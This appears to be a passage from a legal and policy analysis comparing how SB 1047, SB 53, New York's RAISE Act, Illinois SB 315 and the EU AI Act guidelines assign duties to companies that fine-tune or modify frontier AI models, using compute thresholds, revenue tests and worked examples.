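Williams and colleagues proposed that governments start by issuing voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would regulate modifiers directly only if harm from modified models persisted despite these steps. For that case, they sketched conditions that depend mainly on what the modifier did and knew.

The scheme would apply only to modifications of a model that is already regulated. A modifier would have duties if it purposely or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or if it had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks that matter in high-risk fields, or the use of substantial compute. The modifier would then have to register with a regulator and show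 either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk.

The two approaches give very different answers for the same modifications of a covered model:

| Modification | Modifier's duties under SB 1047 | Modifier's duties under the risk-based sketch |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 of fine-tuning on contracts, safeguards intact | None | Probably none |
| $500 of fine-tuning that deliberately removes safeguards | None | Register and address the risk |
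| $50 million of added tools that greatly improve its hacking ability | None | Register and address the risk |
| $40 million of fine-tuning, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, on harmless data | All of a developer's duties | Probably register and show that the risk is acceptable |

The risk-based answers are more sensible in the second and third rows. They resemble the aircraft rules that Williams and colleagues used as a comparison. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe, and regulators ask for more when a change could affect how it flies, whatever the change costs.

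A modifier can count its own FLOP, but it may not know whether it has altered a safeguard "significantly" or whether a risk has become "unacceptable". It may also lack the information about the original model needed to judge. Williams and colleagues accepted this uncertainty in exchange for flexibility. To reduce the burden, they suggested exempting modifiers if the original developer has shown that its model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

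They kept compute as a condition but suggested that it might start very high, for example at 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original models. Under SB 1047 that would have been 10^25 FLOP, a third of the bill's threshold for modifiers. Compute would be only one warning sign among several, so a mistake in the number would matter less. A modifier below the threshold could still have duties if it knowingly removed safeguards, and one above it could meet its duties by showing that the model was no more dangerous than before.

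The sketch would be hardest to enforce against people who intend harm. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to plan an attack will not register, and if the weights are open, the regulator may never learn that the modified version exists. A duty on modifiers would mostly reach those who publish or sell what they make. That would still help, because an attacker may prefer to download a ready-made version without safeguards, and the duty could make such versions harder to find. For modifications made in private, Williams and colleagues' scheme would depend, as SB 1047 did, on what the original developer tested before it released the weights.

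## After the veto: how later laws treat those who modify models

Newsom's main stated objection when he vetoed SB 1047 was that it applied only to models above a certain size and cost. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

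Newsom's veto message does not mention fine-tuning, derivatives or open-weight models, but his objection is relevant to modified models because fine-tuning is a common way to make a specialised model. SB 1047 was meant to leave the original developer responsible for the result when someone lightly fine-tuned a covered model. His objection was stronger for specialised models that a company trained from scratch, or built on a model too small to be covered, because the bill gave nobody duties over those.

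Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that this was the real reason for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he argued that a bill with a lower threshold, or none, would have been even more likely to fail. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which gives this view some support. But its duties are much lighter, so Newsom may have thought that an imperfect threshold mattered less.

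### The California report

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of researchers to advise on a replacement. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

The group's March draft called for thresholds "to be flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted in the law firm BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*. The final report still recommended adaptive thresholds, along with transparency and adverse-event reporting, according to Loring's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the draft, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), agreed and warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete.

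According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report described frontier models as the most capable general-purpose models, which can power many downstream applications. That description fits the models other people build on, but it does not establish when a modified version becomes a frontier model in its own right, or who is then responsible for it.

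Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law, according to California State Assembly committee staff. They called it "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, because it relied on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026.

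### How SB 53 counts compute

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition sets no minimum cost. The FLOP count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

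This rule is clearest when one company does all the training. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model. The company cannot avoid the law by calling the second stage a separate project. The rule will matter more if reinforcement learning's share of training compute keeps growing.

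The rule is less clear when a second company does the later training. The "preceding" model need not be the developer's own, so the compute used to train the original seems to count toward the modified version's total. If so, someone who briefly fine-tunes a frontier model would have made another frontier model.

That does not necessarily make the modifier a "frontier developer", the term for those with duties. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to meet the law's technical specification. There are two ways to read this:

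- The modifier's own compute has to exceed 10^26 FLOP. This gives effect to the words about what the person has used, which would otherwise add almost nothing, since every frontier model has had that much training by definition.
- The modifier may count the original run as well, because the technical specification includes the rule for adding up compute. A student who fine-tuned a frontier model on a rented chip could then be a frontier developer.

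A court would probably choose the first reading, because the second would burden smaller companies behind the frontier, which the legislature said in its findings it wanted to avoid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute count as cumulative, but that concerns which models are covered and does not settle whose compute makes a person a developer.

The table applies the first reading to four cases, two of which also arose under SB 1047.

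| Case | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the last company to train it a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then adds 3 × 10^25 itself | Yes | Yes |
| A firm adds 4 × 10^25 to another company's model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably | Probably not |
| A firm adds 1.1 × 10^26 to the same model | Yes | Yes |
| A firm adds 6 × 10^25 to another company's model of 5 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |

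So a modifier can become a frontier developer, but only with a very large training run. SB 1047 would have made the firm in the second row a developer, because its threshold for fine-tuning a covered model was 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under SB 53, a modifier can probably use more than three times that amount before it has any duties.

The last row shows that SB 53 did not close a gap that SB 1047 had left open. Two unconnected companies can together make a model above the threshold even though neither has used 10^26 FLOP. The second reading would close the gap by making the second company a developer, but it would also make the student one. A clause limited to modifiers whose own training takes a model over the threshold would have covered the second company without covering the student.

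### Revenue instead of training cost

A frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

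The more demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It has to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally.

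The revenue test, like SB 1047's threshold for the cost of compute, is meant to spare those who could not afford to comply. But it measures a company's revenue rather than what it spends on a model, which changes who benefits. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that SB 1047's $100 million minimum would not protect well-funded startups. Under SB 53, a startup that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold almost nothing can train a model with 10^27 FLOP and have only the basic duties, whereas SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as Google.

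Falling compute prices would have let companies train larger models before SB 1047 covered them. SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, so lower prices will instead bring more companies under it, though the smaller ones will have few duties.

Under SB 53, a modifier's revenue matters only after it has become a frontier developer. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that spends $40 million fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would probably have no duties under the law, because it has not used enough compute. SB 1047 would have given it all of a developer's duties. SB 53's revenue test affects how much a developer has to do, so it replaces only part of SB 1047's $10 million minimum, which helped determine whether a modifier was a developer at all.

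The legislature recognised that this leaves some risks uncovered, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. Newsom had given a similar concern as a reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, which postponed dealing with it.

SB 53 is also harder to adjust than SB 1047, which would have let an agency reset the compute thresholds itself. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether people can tell before training that they will be covered and whether outsiders can check this. Both questions would be useful to ask about modifiers, since outsiders rarely know how much compute a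 company has spent on fine-tuning.

### What happened to responsibility for derivatives

SB 53 has no category for derivative models. It does not require the original developer to take reasonable care over other people's versions, account for later fine-tuning in its tests, or keep the ability to shut copies down. It also does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. If a startup spends $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model, SB 53 gives the startup no duties and gives the original developer none specific to the startup's version.

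The original developer may still have to consider modification when planning a release. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable risk that deployment will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of incident. A large developer's framework therefore ought to cover the danger that others will fine-tune published weights. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the state can enforce only the framework the developer has written.

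The duty to report incidents could also reach modified copies. One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Fine-tuning under an open licence is presumably authorised, so it would not count. Another kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, whether or not any modification was authorised. If attackers used a modified open model to cause mass casualties, the original developer would probably have to report it once it discovered the connection, though it could argue that the attackers' version was no longer one of "its" frontier models.

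A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the text does not require that model to be the developer's own. If Google substantially modified another company's frontier model and released the result, it would probably have to publish a report, even if it used little compute. A company that had never trained a frontier model could release the same version without publishing a report.

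### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first used a different test, the cost of compute, to define which developers it covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she and legislative leaders had already agreed to use a $500 million revenue test instead. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amended law closely tracks SB 53.

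The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts compute and defines a frontier developer in the same words as SB 53, so a modifier is in the same position under both, including the doubt about whether the original company's compute counts. Unlike SB 53, New York's text also defines "person", and the definition includes a group acting in concert. If two firms agreed to split a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on someone else's model, they would probably count as one frontier developer under New York's text.

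New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. An original developer could use this to blame a modifier who removed its safeguards, though the provision gives the modifier no duties. The argument would rarely defeat a penalty under the law itself, because a developer is penalized for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements or not following its own framework. A developer that never published its framework, for example, has broken the law no matter who caused the harm. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The argument is more likely to matter in an ordinary injury suit, since the law leaves duties under other laws in place.

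Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its drafters modelled it largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that its definitions and thresholds closely track those in the two earlier laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers.

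The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a difference in wording that could affect modifiers. The engrossed print, an intermediate version of the bill, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one, and omits the words about what the person has used. That makes it slightly easier to argue that a modifier can be a developer because of the original company's compute. It is still more natural to read the definition as excluding the modifier, who did not use that computing power.

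### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act regulates "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning roughly those who develop such a model, or have it developed, and put it on the European market under their own name. The Act allows that fine-tuning may create a new model but does not specify when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the missing criteria. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

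Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed line applies:

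- For an original model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The Commission first considered a single fixed threshold for all modifiers, which its consultation draft set at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on little more than a billion tokens would have crossed it. The final rule instead sets the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute, which for Llama 3.1-405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, some four thousand times higher. SB 1047's drafters had made the opposite change, from a share to a fixed amount.

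The Commission sets the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Dividing the compute of one run by that of another on the same model cancels out the number of parameters and leaves only the ratio of the data. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier reaches the threshold after about 5 trillion, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion. Under a fixed threshold, someone modifying a model ten times larger could use only a tenth as much data.

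That is a good argument for setting the threshold as a share, but it does not show that the share should be a third. The Commission expects modifications on this scale to change a model significantly and believes the original provider cannot reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. It offers no experiments to support the one-third figure, and it accepts that few modifications reach the threshold at present. A compute threshold also misses modifications that use little compute but remove a model's safeguards.

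Under the guidelines, compute is only an indicative criterion, and the test is whether the change is significant. A modifier who spent $500 removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk, and then marketed the result, could therefore in principle become a provider. That seems unlikely in practice, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

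### What counts towards the third

The guidelines specify which compute to include in more detail than any of the American laws. For a model with systemic risk, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, even examples it later discarded. That probably includes the practice attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, which SB 1047 did not address. For other models, the developer must count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30 percent.

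When someone merges two models by combining their weights, the compute used to train both counts towards the merged model's cumulative total. If that compute also counts as compute used for the modification, a person who merged two equally large models on a single computer would pass the one-third threshold without training anything. The Commission probably did not intend this, and a case-by-case assessment would allow it to ignore the second model's training. But the merged model could have capabilities that neither original had, so the assessment should not depend only on how little compute the merging took.

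The guidelines also do not explain how to treat several firms that modify the same model in turn. If three unrelated firms each add 20 percent of the original compute, none of them exceeds the threshold alone, although together they add 60 percent. SB 1047's final text had the same weakness.

Fine-tuning through a company's online service raises a different problem, because the customer chooses the data while the company keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model and treats control of the weights as potentially important. The original provider might then count as having modified its own model, in which case the work would be part of the same model's lifecycle and would not create a new provider.

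### The modifier's duties in Europe

For an ordinary general-purpose model, a modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own changes. It must document the modification and any new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the European Union, it may also have to appoint a representative there. Some of these duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence.

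The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and an open licence gives no exemption. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification. That makes sense for safety tests, since a modifier can hardly test the last quarter of a model's training separately from the rest. The modifier can argue that its version does not pose systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

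Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the original provider and the company that modifies its model may need to comply. The Commission described only modifications above the threshold as impossible to foresee, which suggests that the original provider should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. On 24 August, its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a newer version, because the Commission's publication page,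 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025.

### One modification under each rule

Suppose a company trains a model with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A second company fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the original compute, and sells the result in California and Europe. As in the earlier cases, 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so the fine-tuning costs $50 million.

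| Rule | Line for this modifier | Does the modifier have a developer's or provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP of its own compute, on the likelier reading | Probably not |
| EU guidelines, original compute known or possible to estimate | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably not |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

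The outcome in Europe depends on information that the original company controls. If the modifier can estimate the original model's training compute, its fine-tuning falls well below the threshold; otherwise, its fine-tuning is 15 times the fallback amount, and it takes on all the duties for a model with systemic risk. An original provider could therefore burden companies that build on its model by keeping its figures secret. This would often fail for open-weight models, because the number of parameters is public and a modifier can estimate compute if it also knows roughly how much text went into training.

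When the original model's compute is known, the European threshold for modifiers is higher than SB 1047's compute threshold for every model that SB 1047 would have covered, since a third of anything above 10^26 FLOP is more than 3.3 × 10^25. The European rule is stricter for modifiers of smaller models. If a company added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1-405B, the resulting model would be far too small for SB 1047 or SB 53 to cover. Under the European rule, the company would probably be the provider of a model with systemic risk, because it would have used more than half as much compute as the original.

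Under SB 1047, the company with the $50 million run could have been fined at most $5 million for a first violation, if only its own compute counted toward the penalty. A European provider can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
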